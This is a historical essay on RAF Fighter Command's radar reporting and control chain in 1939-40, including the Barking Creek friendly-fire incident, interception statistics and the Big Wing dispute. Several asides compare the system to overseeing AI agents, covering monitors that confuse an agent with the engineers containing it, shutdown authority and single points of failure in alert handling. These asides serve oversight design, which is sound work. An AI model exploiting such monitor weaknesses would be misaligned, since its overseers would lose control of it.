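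Most of the judgement came at the fourth step. The filterer needed to know the habits of each station and how far to trust the crew on duty. The hardest choice was when to put down the arrow, because doing it too early could send fighters to the wrong place and waiting too long could leave them on the ground. Suppose a station reports a bomber twice, one minute apart. At 240 miles an hour, the bomber has flown 4 miles between reports. If the first plot is 2 miles too far to the left and the second is 2 miles too far to the right, the line between them points 45 degrees away from the true course. If the two reports are five minutes apart, the bomber has flown 20 miles and the same errors change the apparent course by only 11 degrees, but the extra four minutes use a fifth of the 20-minute time budget.

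Filterers removed duplicate plots, cancelled tracks that looked false and straightened those that zigzagged. Straightening was usually right, because aircraft do not jump from side to side, but it made a real turn harder to recognise at first. The finished track gave the operations rooms one position and one direction but, apart from the provisional X, little sign of how far the stations had disagreed. A Group commander could act on it quickly but could not check the filterer's work.

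In the early years staff worked out grid references by hand. An electromechanical calculator, nicknamed the "fruit machine", later took over this work, including the corrections for each station's known errors. This was a fixed calculation with a right answer, unlike deciding when a few doubtful plots amounted to a raid.

A raid kept its track number as it crossed the country. At each Observer Corps centre on the coast, a "Sea Plotter" received the radar tracks and warned the posts ahead to look out for the raids. The observers then continued the same track inland. If they found a raid that radar had missed, they gave it a number that showed which centre had reported it first. Accounts differ on how radar tracks reached the Sectors. Wood says the Groups passed them on, while Dowding describes direct lines from the filter room to Groups and Sectors at once, which would have saved the time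 of a relay.

### Friend or enemy

A radar echo did not show whose aircraft had produced it. Dowding therefore kept liaison officers from Bomber Command and Coastal Command permanently on duty in the filter room, with all the available information about their own commands' flights. A track that matched a planned flight in position, time and direction was probably British.

This method was weak because it treated a track as hostile if nobody could account for it. A British bomber that was lost or late could look hostile, and so could a civil aircraft that neither command knew about.

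Transponders, later called IFF ("identification friend or foe"), gave more direct evidence by marking the echoes of British aircraft as friendly. Practical work on them began at Bawdsey in 1937, but they became generally available only during 1940. A marked echo was good evidence of a friendly aircraft, but an unmarked echo was much weaker evidence of an enemy, since the transponder could be broken, switched off or missing.

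How strongly a missing transponder signal suggests an enemy aircraft depends on how many aircraft of each side are flying. Suppose that 90 of 100 tracks are British and ten are German, and that the transponder works on 80 per cent of the British ones. It then clears 72 tracks and leaves 28 unmarked, of which 18, almost two thirds, are British. In the first week of the war, few aircraft carried a transponder, and almost all the aircraft over England were British.

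The last large rehearsal began on 11 August 1939, when bombers returning from exercises over France made mock attacks on Britain. No. 11 Group, which defended London and the south-east, called the radar information and plotting "consistently first-rate" and said it had allowed interceptions at the coast. Dowding wrote that the defenders normally tracked and intercepted daylight raids "with ease and regularity". The exercise was strong evidence that the chain could follow a daylight raid coming in from the sea, but much weaker evidence about identification, because the raiders were British aircraft on planned flights and neither side would open fire.

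### The Battle of Barking Creek

On 6 September 1939, less than four weeks after those exercises began, RAF fighters shot down two of their own aircraft over eastern England. Pilots named the incident after Barking Creek, which was several miles away and a standing joke in the music halls. *The Battle of Barking Creek* (Black, 2020) provides the most detailed reconstruction, based on squadron record books and a pilot's statement released in 2014.

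At about 6.15 that morning, in thick fog, a searchlight battery on Mersea Island in Essex heard an aircraft overhead and reported it to No. 11 Group, which ordered the fighter sector at North Weald to investigate. No. 151 Squadron took off at 6.30 with twelve Hurricanes, and No. 56 Squadron followed ten minutes later with twelve more and two reserves. At 6.45 twelve Spitfires of No. 74 Squadron took off from Hornchurch. In all, 116 aircraft went up from bases across the south-east, and another 24 prepared to follow.

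A fault at the Chain Home station at Canewdon, near Southend, caused this escalation. The station's electronic block had failed, so aircraft behind it appeared on the screen as if they were in front. A squadron climbing over the airfield at North Weald, about 25 miles west of Canewdon, would therefore have appeared about 25 miles east of the station, over the outer Thames Estuary. If the fighters then flew east towards the station, the false raid would have approached it from the sea.

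Controllers sent up fighters to meet the raid. These appeared as more raiders, so the controllers sent up more fighters. If each squadron created one false raid, and controllers sent one more squadron to meet each false raid, the alarm would continue until no squadrons were left. A monitor that could not tell an AI agent's actions from those of the engineers trying to contain the agent might cause the same kind of loop.

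Identification by elimination gave no protection against this fault. Even a perfect record of British flights would have shown no RAF aircraft over the estuary, because the real ones were inland, and so would have supported the wrong label. According to an unsigned account on the website Weapons and Warfare, it took fifteen minutes to confirm that no RAF aircraft were in the area, so staff marked the plots as hostile. Neighbouring stations should have reported nothing at the false position, which was a clue but not proof, because a station could also miss a real formation.

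The last check was the pilots' eyesight. Flight Lieutenant Adolph Malan, leading six of the Spitfires, saw aircraft ahead and ordered an attack. Two of his pilots, Vincent Byrne and John Freeborn, dived on a pair flying some way from the main group and took them for German Messerschmitts. The aircraft were No. 56 Squadron's two reserve Hurricanes. Freeborn's fire killed Pilot Officer Montagu Hulton-Harrop, the first RAF fighter pilot to die in the war. Byrne hit Frank Rose's aircraft, but Rose survived a crash-landing near Ipswich. On the way home Freeborn began to attack a third aircraft, which he thought was a German bomber, until another pilot flew in front of him to stop him. The controllers had told these pilots to expect the enemy, so their sightings were not an independent check on the radar.

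The usual account differs from Black's on several points.

| Question | Usual account | Black's account |
|---|---|---|
| What started the alarm? | False radar plots of aircraft approaching from the east | A real aircraft, heard from the ground |
| Who took off first? | No. 56 Squadron | No. 151 Squadron, ten minutes earlier |
| Why were so many fighters up? | The North Weald commander sent 14 after an order for six | Canewdon's false raids led to launches from many bases |
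| Why were two Hurricanes trailing? | Two eager reserve pilots had taken off without permission | Rose was obeying orders and took off late |

Black's version is more convincing on the number of fighters. Eight extra Hurricanes from one squadron cannot explain why 116 aircraft were in the air, and squadron records written at the time are better evidence for take-off times than stories retold for decades. The evidence on the two reserve pilots is thinner. Rose wrote that his squadron commander had ordered him to his aircraft, and that he had to change to a reserve machine after another officer's engine would not start. He then caught up with Hulton-Harrop. Rose had a reason to show that he had followed orders, and his statement is better evidence about himself than about Hulton-Harrop.

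The origin of the alarm is also uncertain. Dowding said in 1954 that the first aircraft had been a Dutch civilian one. Hobson writes in *A preliminary study of air-to-air fractricide incidents involving Royal Air Force aircraft* that six German Heinkel bombers flew up the Thames Estuary and turned back as the fighters took off. He also reports that British anti-aircraft guns were firing at the Hurricanes, which made the Spitfire pilots assume the Hurricanes were hostile. Hobson admits that the details are still confused. According to the Weapons and Warfare account, Canewdon was plotting formations of up to twenty aircraft soon after six o'clock, before any of these squadrons had taken off. If that is right, the false alarm had already begun when the fighters were launched, though launching them made it worse.

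### The court martial and the changes

The RAF arrested Byrne and Freeborn when they landed, and a court martial tried them in secret on 17 October. Black places the trial at Hendon, but others place it at Bentley Priory. The available records suggest that the prosecution focused on whether the two should have recognised the Hurricanes before firing. Malan testified that he had cancelled his order by radio once he realised the aircraft were friendly. Neither of the accused had heard him do so, and their barrister called Malan a "bare-faced liar". The court acquitted both men and treated the death as an accident of war.

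Black suggests how Malan could have been telling the truth. Some fighters carried a device that sent out a locating signal and cut off the pilot's ordinary radio channel for 14 seconds in every minute. If Malan's aircraft had one, which nobody has established, it could have interrupted his second order. Black considers this highly likely if the device was active, but a three-second order given at a random moment would overlap with the interruption only about 28 per cent of the time.

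Staff discovered the Canewdon fault about a week after the shooting, so the RAF had known about it for a month when the trial opened. They were supposed to have corrected it earlier in 1939. The sector commander at North Weald, whom the usual account blames for sending too many fighters, had returned to engineering duties before the end of September. The trial dealt with the two pilots at the end of the chain, although the false raid report had passed through every earlier stage.

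The incident made the delay in fitting transponders harder to ignore. The RAF also improved recognition training for pilots and people on the ground, and radar operators got better at distinguishing British aircraft from German ones. According to Black, these measures had resolved the problems by the summer of 1940. Hobson's figures support a narrower conclusion. Even when the filter room labelled a track correctly, the pilot still had to recognise the aircraft, and Hobson counted 112 wartime incidents in which RAF or Allied aircraft mistakenly destroyed RAF aircraft in the air, with 135 deaths. About 18 of these incidents happened during the battles of France and Britain in 1940.

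## Who decided what in the summer of 1940

Once the filter room had turned plots into a track, people at four levels decided how to respond. Fighter Command's headquarters identified the aircraft as friendly or hostile and, if it was unclear which Group should deal with a raid, assigned it to one. The Group commander chose which Sector would meet the raid and how many fighters to send. The Sector commander picked the squadrons and guided them towards the enemy. The pilots then had to see the enemy aircraft before they could attack. During the fighting, duty officers called controllers gave most of the Group and Sector orders.

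### Why headquarters did not direct the fighters

Dowding thought it "quite impossible" to control tactics from his headquarters. He expected that in heavy fighting even Group commanders would be too busy to deal with the details of an interception.

The number of radio messages helps to explain this. On 27 September 1940, No. 11 Group ordered up 21 squadrons, according to the Air Ministry's popular 1941 account of the battle. The Group had seven Sectors, so each had about three squadrons to guide. If every squadron needed one order a minute, a controller with three squadrons would have to speak every 20 seconds. A single controller for all 21 would have to speak about every three seconds, and one for all 59 squadrons of Fighter Command about every second. In his talk printed by Probert and Cox, Derek Wood said one Sector could handle at most six squadrons. He also said that radio signals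 could become too faint to hear when a Sector took over a neighbour's aircraft. A distant headquarters therefore could not simply have spoken to the pilots itself.

Headquarters kept the job of identifying aircraft because it required knowing about British flights all over the country. If each Group had identified its own raids, two Groups could have given the same formation different labels as it crossed their boundary. Headquarters also normally set tactical methods, but there was no time to consult it during the heaviest fighting. Air Vice-Marshal Keith Park, who commanded No. 11 Group, changed his methods from day to day on his own initiative and discussed them with Dowding when he could. The Association of RAF Fighter Control Officers calls the arrangement centralised command and decentralised control.

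Dowding's authority was of little use where he had no telephone line. Army field units had their own anti-aircraft guns and moved often, so he did not always know where the guns were or even that they existed. Nobody could warn their crews that raiders were coming or that British fighters were overhead. Dowding found this a particular handicap at night.

### What a controller could see

Each operations room had a large map table, marked with the grid that everyone in the system used. Fighter Command's table covered the whole country, and those at Groups and Sectors covered smaller areas. Plotters moved markers for the raids and the British fighters. Lights on the wall of a Group's room showed what every squadron was doing, such as waiting on the ground, engaging the enemy or returning to land. The controller could also see the weather at his airfields, and liaison officers from the guns,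 searchlights and Observer Corps sat in the room. A Sector controller could also listen in to a nearby Observer Corps centre, and might learn that part of a formation had come down low while the rest stayed high.

The wall lights depended on what the Sectors reported. Park complained that some Sectors were reporting fewer fit pilots and aircraft than they had listed the evening before, and that Group controllers were not checking. Cox reprints his complaint among the orders in *No 11 Group Instructions to Controllers and Analysis*. The printed copy is dated 11 September, but Cox places it on 16 September, which fits better because the complaint criticises how controllers had carried out an order of the 11th.

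Squadrons on duty waited at Available (20 minutes' notice), Readiness (5 minutes) or Stand-by (2 minutes). Park's orders also used a 15-minute version of Available. Readiness was the highest state in normal use. At Stand-by, pilots sat in their aircraft with the engines off, facing into the wind. A Released squadron did not have to fly until a set hour, so its members could train, service aircraft or play games, and some could leave the station.

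In good weather a Group usually kept part of its force at Readiness and the rest at two levels of Available. When a raid came, the Readiness squadrons took off and the others moved up a state to become the reserve.

Controllers needed a reserve because fighters soon ran short of fuel. If every fighter took off to meet the first wave, a later one could arrive while they were all refuelling. In *German Air Attacks on England*, a report written during the battle, Park (1940) called this the main problem of early August. The Germans would attack the Kent coast to draw up the British fighters, then send their main force against another part of the south coast 30 or 40 minutes later. Bomb damage to the radar stations made it harder to tell which attack was which. The Group controller therefore had to leave some squadrons on the ground while a raid was visibly approaching.

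### How pip-squeak located the fighters

The RAF called the fighters' automatic locating signal pip-squeak. For about 14 seconds of every minute, a clock in the aircraft switched the radio from speech to another frequency, and the radio sent a steady tone. A squadron had up to four sections, which set their clocks 15 seconds apart so that they transmitted in turn. The ground staff could tell from the time which section they were hearing.

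Two or three direction-finding stations in each Sector took a bearing on the fighters' radio tone and telephoned it to the Sector's headquarters. Plotters there pulled a string across a map from each station's position along its reported bearing. The fighters were where the strings crossed. Two strings crossed at a single point even when one of the bearings was wrong. Three strings usually formed a small triangle. A large triangle meant that at least one bearing was wrong, whereas a filtered radar track gave controllers no such sign of error.

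A pilot could switch the tone off in combat to keep his radio free for speech, but the Sector then lost his position. To get it back, controllers would ask him whether his "cockerel" was crowing.

Some of the newer Sectors had no direction-finding stations. Their controllers relied on dead reckoning, which required a good estimate of the wind at each height.

Pip-squeak also worked only for stations tuned to the right frequency. When fighters from No. 12 Group, to the north, flew over No. 11 Group's area, the direction-finding stations there could not always locate them, and the Observer Corps sometimes reported them as German. In late October, No. 12 Group fitted two aircraft in its main formation with crystals, which set a radio's frequency, to match a No. 11 Group Sector.

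The fighter and raid markers on a controller's table showed positions of different ages. A pip-squeak position was up to about a minute old, and a fighter flying at 300 miles an hour covers 5 miles in a minute. Cox estimates that radar information took about four minutes to reach the tables, by which time a bomber flying at 240 miles an hour had moved 16 miles. Controllers therefore had to send fighters to a point well ahead of the raid's marker.

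### One raid, minute by minute

Suppose a Chain Home station detects bombers 80 miles from the Kent coast, flying towards London at 240 miles an hour and 20,000 feet. London is nearly 70 miles beyond the coast. The track takes four minutes to reach the tables. Allow one minute for the Group and Sector to decide, and the full five minutes for squadrons at Readiness to take off. Park told his controllers that an average Spitfire squadron needed 13 minutes, and an average Hurricane squadron 16, to climb from the ground to 20,000 feet.

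| Minutes after first echo | Position of the raid | What the defenders are doing |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80 miles out | A radar station detects the raid |
| 4 | 64 miles out | The track appears on Group and Sector tables |
| 5 | 60 miles out | The Sector orders its squadrons up |
| 10 | 40 miles out | The squadrons leave the ground |
| 20 | Crossing the coast | The fighters are still climbing |
| 23 | 12 miles inland | Spitfires reach 20,000 feet |
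| 26 | 24 miles inland | Hurricanes reach 20,000 feet |
| 37 | Over London | |

Even with no mistakes, the 20 minutes before the raid reaches the coast are not enough, but the defenders can still succeed because the bombers need another 17 minutes to reach London. Park's orders in early September were to meet the main attack between the coast and the line of Sector airfields. He also wrote that German bombers rarely flew above 16,000 feet by day, so the Hurricanes he sent against them could often stop climbing sooner. The Spitfires usually had to go higher to fight the escorts.

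A squadron's state of preparedness made a large difference. Spitfires at Stand-by would reach 20,000 feet at minute 20, just as the bombers crossed the coast, while those at Available would get there at minute 38, when the bombers were over London. Two squadrons climbing together needed 10 to 12 per cent longer than one. For Spitfires that was about a minute and a half, in which the bombers flew another 6 miles. Three squadrons needed 15 to 18 per cent longer, and in cloud they could take another 5 to 15 minutes to find each other.

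Many raids began much closer than 80 miles. The Strait of Dover is about 21 miles wide at its narrowest, and a bomber could cross it in little more than five minutes. Cox nevertheless puts the warning time for a raid building up over the Pas de Calais, the nearest part of France, at about 20 minutes. Much of that warning must have come from watching the bombers climb and form up before they set out.

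By October the Germans were sending fast, high-flying fighters that carried bombs, and warning times shrank. Sometimes bombs fell on south-east London 17 minutes after the first radar plot. Reporting took four minutes and climbing took 13, which left no time for a decision or a take-off. Park concluded that only squadrons already in the air, plus one or two at Stand-by, could intercept these raids before they reached London, so he began to keep fighters on patrol throughout the day. Dowding wrote that such patrols "cut at the roots" of a system designed to keep aircraft on the ground until they had a target.

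### Yellow, red and green

Fighter Command's headquarters also used the same tracks to run the public air raid warnings for almost the whole country. It divided Britain into about 130 warning districts, whose boundaries followed the telephone network. The average district was about 26 miles across, and a bomber could cross it in six or seven minutes.

When raiders were 20 minutes away, the air raid warning officer sent a yellow message as a preliminary caution. Operators at headquarters kept lines open to the main telephone exchanges in London, Liverpool and Glasgow, which passed the message on to approved recipients such as the police and fire stations. If the threat remained about five minutes later, a red message set off the sirens. A green message meant that the raiders had passed, and the sirens sounded the all-clear.

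For the raid in the table, London's yellow warning would be due at minute 17 and its red at about minute 22, a quarter of an hour before the bombers arrived. A town on the Kent coast would get less warning, because the raid was only 20 minutes away when the radar station first detected it. The yellow message could not go out until the track appeared at minute 4, and the sirens would sound at about minute 9, leaving 11 minutes.

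The two stages let officials act on weak evidence without stopping everyone's work. In the five minutes between yellow and red, the filter room received more plots. If the raid turned away, the officer could leave the sirens off. A purple message, added later for use at night, told docks, railway yards and factories to put out exposed lights but did not warn the public. Those sites could therefore keep working with the lights on until the last few minutes.

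If the filter room labelled a British formation hostile, the pilots might discover the mistake when they saw the aircraft, but the people in the shelters had no way to check.

### Orders written before the raid

A controller could decide in a minute or so because Park had already settled many questions in numbered instructions. On 19 August he told controllers to engage large formations over land or within gliding distance of the coast, because the Group could not spare the pilots it might lose in the sea. They were to send as few squadrons as possible against the German fighters and concentrate on the bombers. If all the squadrons around London were in action, controllers were to ask for outside help to patrol three named airfields.

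The instruction of 11 September assigned squadrons to the waves of an attack according to their state of preparedness. Squadrons at Readiness went up in pairs to meet the first wave, with Spitfires against the high fighter screen and Hurricanes against the bombers and their close escort. Squadrons at 15 minutes' notice moved to Readiness and met the second wave. Those at 20 minutes' notice protected factories and airfields or reinforced the others. On 17 October, Park added a list of steps for controllers to start as soon as the table showed enemy formations over the French coast.

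These rules were only as reliable as the information that triggered them. Under another instruction of 17 October, controllers were to ask neighbouring Groups for two or three squadrons when the enemy appeared to have more than 150 aircraft. Radar estimates of a raid's size could be wrong by 300 per cent, so a raid of 40 might look like 160. Asking too early wasted fuel and tired some pilots, but waiting too long could leave airfields unprotected.

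Park left room for judgement with phrases such as "whenever time permits", and he explained which rule took priority when two conflicted. Controllers were normally to wait until squadrons had reached their height and joined up in pairs, unless waiting would let bombers reach their targets without a fight. He also sent this instruction, dated 4 October, to squadron commanders so they would understand why they sometimes had to attack from below or alone.

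People were in the loop, since squadrons stayed on the ground until a controller ordered them up. But the controller's choice was fairly narrow: whether the raid was probably real, which wave it belonged to, and which squadrons were ready. The operator of an AI agent could likewise decide in advance which alerts justify blocking an action and who can order a shutdown.

### Who could change an order

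People along the chain could change a decision as well as carry it out, and this did not always help. On 7 September, Park described how this affected his orders about height. The Group would send a squadron to 16,000 feet. The Sector controller would add one or two thousand, and the squadron would add another two thousand, hoping to have no German fighters above it. The squadron arrived at 19,000 or 20,000 feet and became involved with the enemy's fighter screen, while some of the bombers passed below 15,000. On one occasion the day before, only seven of 18 squadrons had engaged the enemy.

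Each addition to the height was reasonable to the person who made it, because a fighter caught from above was in serious danger. But the Group controller had chosen the original height to reach the bombers, and nothing on his table showed that others had changed it.

Controllers used short code words that pilots could remember: "scramble" meant take off, "vector 230" meant fly on a course of 230 degrees, and "angels 18" meant 18,000 feet. The Germans were listening and worked out some of the code. When they seemed to be using the heights to attack from above, Dowding told controllers to give a false height, so that "angels 18" meant 21,000 feet. More than once, German fighters dived on a British patrol and were themselves attacked from above.

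Groups had to agree on changes between them. No. 10 Group, to the west, promised to consult No. 11 Group before withdrawing squadrons it had sent to help, and Park told his own controllers to inform No. 10 Group before withdrawing theirs. A Group could ask a neighbour for help but could not command the neighbour's squadrons, which later led to disputes.

The Observer Corps could probably also correct the picture by starting a track for a raid that radar had missed. Wood describes separate numbers for the observers' own raids, which would have had no purpose if observers could only continue tracks that the filter room had already identified, as the Association of RAF Fighter Control Officers says. If Wood is right, observers had a chance to catch an error at the radar stations before it passed through the whole chain.

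### The pilot's eyes

A Sector controller could change the fighters' course as often as he liked until their leader saw the enemy and called "tally-ho". Responsibility then passed to the leader, who decided how to attack. The controller took over again when the fighting ended and the pilots needed a course home. The ground staff could not confirm a target before a pilot fired, because they had only markers on a table.

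The pilot, who had the best view, therefore made the last check. A manager who approves an AI agent's action from a written summary is in a position closer to the controller's, and nobody checks the real target as the pilot did unless the organisation assigns someone to do it. The pilot's check was also fallible. A pilot who had been told from the ground to expect Germans was more likely to identify aircraft as German, as the shooting down of two Hurricanes in September 1939 had shown.

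Pilots also gave information to everyone else. At first, squadron leaders gave little thought to reporting what they saw, since they were about to go into action. On 26 August, Park ordered them to report the number of bombers and fighters, their height, course and approximate position as soon as they sighted the enemy. Controllers could then direct other squadrons to the raid if they had missed it because of cloud or poor observer reports.

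In September Park sent up a single Spitfire to shadow raids and report on them. The pilot radioed the Sector, which relayed his messages to the Group. A special reconnaissance flight took over the work in October, and a receiver at Group headquarters picked up its messages directly, avoiding the delay of the relay. The pilots had orders to avoid combat, but in the first ten days German aircraft attacked them seven times and shot down four. After that they flew in pairs.

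All of this depended on pilots being able to see the enemy. On a clear day, a controller only had to bring fighters within a few miles of a large formation, because the pilots could find it by sight from there. At night, the same accuracy was usually useless unless searchlights had lit up the bomber, and even by day a single aircraft could escape by staying in cloud.

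## How well the system worked in 1940, and why

A controller's job ended when the pilots saw the enemy, so one measure of the Dowding system is how often they did. The usual figure, about 90 per cent, comes from *The Battle of Britain*, a wartime pamphlet that the Ministry of Information (1941) issued for the Air Ministry. According to the pamphlet, which does not define the rate, 30 per cent had counted as satisfactory in pre-war exercises and 50 per cent as very good, but in the battle the rate rose to "seventy-five, ninety, and sometimes a hundred".

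The interception rate depends greatly on how it is defined. Suppose a controller sends five squadrons of 12 aircraft against one raid. Only one squadron finds it, and eight of its pilots get close enough to fire. The interception rate is 100 per cent if counted by raids, 20 per cent if counted by squadrons, and 13 per cent if counted by sorties (one flight by one aircraft).

In the pamphlet's examples, which count squadrons, all 21 that No. 11 Group ordered up on 27 September reported seeing the enemy, and 20 out of 21 met the Germans in the morning battle of 15 September. These were two of the heaviest days of the fighting, when large formations were easiest to find. The pre-war figures are also hard to reconcile with the exercises of 1928 and 1931, in which the defenders intercepted more than 80 per cent of daylight raids. The apparent rise from 50 to 90 per cent may therefore compare two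 different things.

Dowding read the pamphlet before he wrote his despatch and called it admirable "for public consumption". He corrected its figure for the Hurricane's speed, which was about 30 miles an hour too high, and its claim that the fighter squadrons were stronger at the end of the battle than at the beginning, which he thought could encourage complacency. He did not challenge the interception rates, but he claimed only that controllers had made interceptions "in a good percentage of occasions by day".

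### Counting sorties

*Backs to the Wall*, an article on what the RAF later learned from the Battle of Britain, reports a 1952 study by Fighter Command's research branch. The study covered the 54 days from 8 August to 30 September 1940, when British fighters flew 34,967 operational sorties.

| Rate | What it measures |
|---|---|
| 75 to 100 per cent | Probably squadrons that saw the enemy, on an unknown selection of days |
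| 31 per cent | Sorties ordered to intercept that engaged the enemy, over 54 days |
| 23 per cent | All operational sorties that engaged the enemy, over the same 54 days |

The article's weekly figures add up to 7,816 sorties that engaged, which is slightly over 22 per cent.

The record of No. 249 Squadron shows how the high and low figures can both be right. On 27 September, 34 of its 36 sorties engaged the enemy. Three days later it flew another 36 and none did. Over the month, 161 of its 641 sorties (25 per cent) engaged. On 18 of the 29 days for which the article gives figures, nobody in the squadron fought.

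A sortie could succeed without a fight, as when fighters guarded an airfield and no bombers came. About 69 per cent of all sorties were launched to meet a raid, 21 per cent were patrols over a Sector, and the rest mostly protected shipping. If 31 per cent of the sorties launched to meet a raid engaged, they would account for roughly 7,500 of the 7,816 engagements. The other 10,800 sorties would then have produced only a few hundred, a rate of less than 7 per cent. Ground control explains only part of this gap, because many patrols flew when there was no raid to meet.

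*Backs to the Wall* attributes the low overall proportion of fighters that engaged the enemy to the "rudimentary" warning and control of the time. Bombers flying at 190 miles an hour could get from the Pas de Calais to London in less than 30 minutes, so No. 11 Group often had to send squadrons singly. Towards the end of September, the Germans were making deeper raids on London. The system had the same nodes as in August but more time to respond, and the proportion of fighters that engaged rose to nearly 40 per cent, and once to 78 per cent.

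### What the system missed and miscounted

Nobody can calculate what share of raids the defenders intercepted, because nobody knows how many raids there were. Suppose the defenders recorded 40 raids and intercepted 36, or 90 per cent. If another ten had crossed the coast unrecorded, the real rate would be 72 per cent. Dowding accepted that whole formations might have gone unrecorded, and he thought estimates of the attackers' strength were probably too low on days of heavy fighting.

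These gaps were a problem for Dowding as well as for historians. He wanted to know what ratio of losses would bring an attack to a standstill, but to work that out he needed the number of attackers, which neither radar nor pilots could supply reliably.

He also needed the number of aircraft shot down, and those figures were also poor. The pamphlet put German losses on 15 September at 185. The true number was 59, according to Group Captain Tom Gleave, a veteran of the battle who spoke at the 1990 symposium edited by Probert and Cox. Dowding knew that two pilots sometimes fired at the same aircraft without realising it. He expected such errors to balance out because some aircraft reported only as damaged would never have reached home, but the errors clearly did not balance out on 15 September.

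Darkness and cloud caused a different kind of failure, because they hid raiders from pilots even when the controllers had tracked them correctly. In September a single bomber used cloud cover to reach central London by day and bomb Buckingham Palace. At night pilots generally struggled to find bombers, and the Germans moved most of their bombing to the night as their losses in daylight grew too heavy. The RAF responded with radar that could guide a fighter much closer to its target, but it came too late for the battle.

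### The filter room under load

Operational researchers, scientists who studied how equipment and procedures performed in use, had criticised the filter room months before the battle. In a report of 11 January 1940, they concluded that a room meant to combine radar reports had become something much more complicated. They thought too much control took place there and that its work was of "appallingly low standards".

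It is unclear whether the report was too harsh or the staff had fixed the problems by the summer. The sortie figures can't settle this, because a pilot could miss a raid for many reasons besides a badly filtered track. But the report shows that experience alone had not made the room reliable, since its staff had by then been filtering plots at Bawdsey or Bentley Priory for more than two years.

The volume of plots was itself a problem. If filterers can process 20 plots a minute and 25 arrive, 50 are waiting after ten minutes. A new plot then waits two and a half minutes, during which a bomber at 240 miles an hour flies 10 miles. On several occasions the filter room asked some radar stations to stop reporting. Later, stations reported several formations as a single plot. Both measures kept the tracks up to date, but the first increased the risk of missing a raid and the second made it harder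 to count the aircraft.

Critics in the RAF and the Air Ministry wanted each Group to have its own filter room, which would spread the work and prevent one bomb or broken cable from depriving the whole country of filtered radar tracks. Dowding repeatedly refused. He dismissed a request from the Air Council on 27 September, and on 1 October the Air Staff summoned and overruled him. He then delayed the change until every fighter carried an improved transponder, the IFF Mark II.

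The delay suggests that his main concern was that separate rooms might label the same formation differently. Reliable transponders would make that much less likely.

Moving filtering to the Groups would also have relieved the overload less than an even split of the work, because most of the big daylight raids came over south-east England. If 80 per cent of the plots on a heavy day concerned No. 11 Group, its own filter room would still have had to handle 80 per cent of the work. Protection against bombing was a stronger reason for separate rooms. An organisation that sends every alert about its AI agents through one team has to make a similar choice between keeping a single consistent picture and having another team that can take over if the first fails.

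German bombing disrupted the Sector operations rooms. Biggin Hill's staff had to move to an emergency operations room where, according to Kenneth Porter, No. 11 Group's chief signals officer, the facilities were so poor that they could control only one squadron. Kenley's staff moved into a butcher's shop. Park wanted every Sector to move to its emergency room, but Porter told him that this would lose the war. With help from the Army and the Post Office, Porter had properly equipped replacements ready in about three weeks.

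Radar stations also needed backups. After bombs damaged the station at Poling in Sussex, a mobile set was working in nearby woods within about a day and a half. Its signal was weaker, but German listeners across the Channel heard it and thought the station was intact.

### The Big Wing

The most damaging dispute of the battle was between two Groups. Park, in No. 11 Group, sent his squadrons up singly or in pairs to break up raids before they could bomb. Air Vice-Marshal Trafford Leigh-Mallory, who commanded No. 12 Group to the north, preferred to send three to five squadrons together. This formation became known as the Big Wing, and Squadron Leader Douglas Bader led it from Duxford, near Cambridge. Leigh-Mallory believed it would destroy more bombers and lose fewer fighters.

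Park wanted to protect the target of the current raid, while Leigh-Mallory wanted to make later raids smaller. Leigh-Mallory's idea already had support in the Air Ministry. In August 1938 Sholto Douglas, who had arranged the Biggin Hill trials, wrote that it was "immaterial in the long view" whether a bomber was shot down before or after it had dropped its bombs.

This made some sense. A bomber force that loses 5 per cent of its aircraft on each raid has 60 per cent left after ten raids, while one that loses 10 per cent each time has 35 per cent left. But the defenders had to survive the first few raids, and in early September the targets included the airfields and operations rooms that any later interception would depend on.

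Dowding had considered the problem before the war. In March 1939 he warned that sending up too many fighters against a small attack would leave them refuelling when the main attack arrived, but he thought it bad tactics to "nibble" at the enemy with small forces. That August he wrote that the squadron would always be the largest practical unit.

Veterans still disagreed at the 1990 symposium about whether a wing could arrive in time. Gleave, who had flown in No. 11 Group, said even the best wings needed 45 to 48 minutes to form up and reach 20,000 feet, and only seven of the 32 sent up had arrived in time. Air Marshal Sir Denis Crowley-Milling, who had flown next to Bader, said the squadrons took off within six minutes. He remembered climbing straight towards the enemy, without circling to form up, and reaching altitude in about 25 minutes.

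These figures lead to opposite conclusions about whether the wing could arrive in time. The raid in the earlier minute-by-minute example reached London 37 minutes after the first echo. If No. 12 Group received its orders at minute 5, its wing would be at 20,000 feet by minute 36 by Crowley-Milling's figures, just ahead of the bombers. By Gleave's, it would get there at minute 50 or later, when the bombers were on their way home. If Crowley-Milling was right about the climb and Gleave was right about the seven wings in 32, many of the calls for help must have come too late.

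It is also uncertain whether the wing shot down more aircraft. When more pilots fire into the same formation, two are more likely to claim the same bomber, so a large wing would tend to exaggerate its claims more than a single squadron. The historian Vincent Orange, whose sympathies were with Park, described a paper exercise in January 1941 in which Leigh-Mallory tried to prove his case by refighting a raid from the previous September. Leigh-Mallory failed to intercept the raid on its way in, and the imaginary bombers hit Kenley and Biggin Hill while the fighters based there were still on the ground. The exercise is evidence that he handled one raid badly, which is only indirect evidence against wings.

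The quarrel lasted because a Group could only ask its neighbour for help, so neither commander had the authority to settle it. Park regarded the neighbouring squadrons as reinforcements that would do what he asked, while Leigh-Mallory thought they should be free to fight independently over No. 11 Group's area.

Ray (1992), in *'Dowding should go'*, traces both interpretations to arrangements that had been vague since before the war. In July 1939 a government committee called for squadrons to be able to reinforce other areas, but left open who would control them there. After the air exercises that August, officers identified the handover of raids between Groups as a particular difficulty, and they never properly solved the problem. A month later Dowding told Leigh-Mallory that he had delegated tactical control "almost completely" but had kept strategic control. This left unclear whether No.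 12 Group had to follow a request from No. 11 Group.

Ray blames Dowding for failing to intervene, and the criticism is largely justified. Dowding had good reason not to direct individual interceptions from headquarters, but he could have issued a standing order on what help one Group had to give another, which would have taken no time during a raid. His views were also less clear than they had been in 1939. According to Crowley-Milling, when Leigh-Mallory reported on his first wing operations in September, Dowding wrote that Leigh-Mallory was "thinking along the right lines".

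The Air Ministry held an inquiry into daytime tactics on 17 October and removed Dowding from command on 24 November. Douglas replaced him, and Leigh-Mallory took over No. 11 Group from Park. Orange thought the failure to stop the night bombers did more to end Dowding's command than the quarrel over wings. If one team runs an AI agent and another has the authority to stop it, the organisation similarly needs to decide beforehand whose instruction prevails.

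### Radar without a working chain

Two other battles show what could happen when radar detected a raid but the rest of the chain did not work. On 18 December 1939, in the Battle of the Heligoland Bight, a small force of RAF bombers flew towards Wilhelmshaven on the German coast. A German Freya radar detected them when they were an hour from their target, but its operators had no way to pass this to the fighters. The only radar reports that reached the pilots came from a naval set near the target, too late to help much. More than 100 German aircraft took off, and fewer than half found the bombers.

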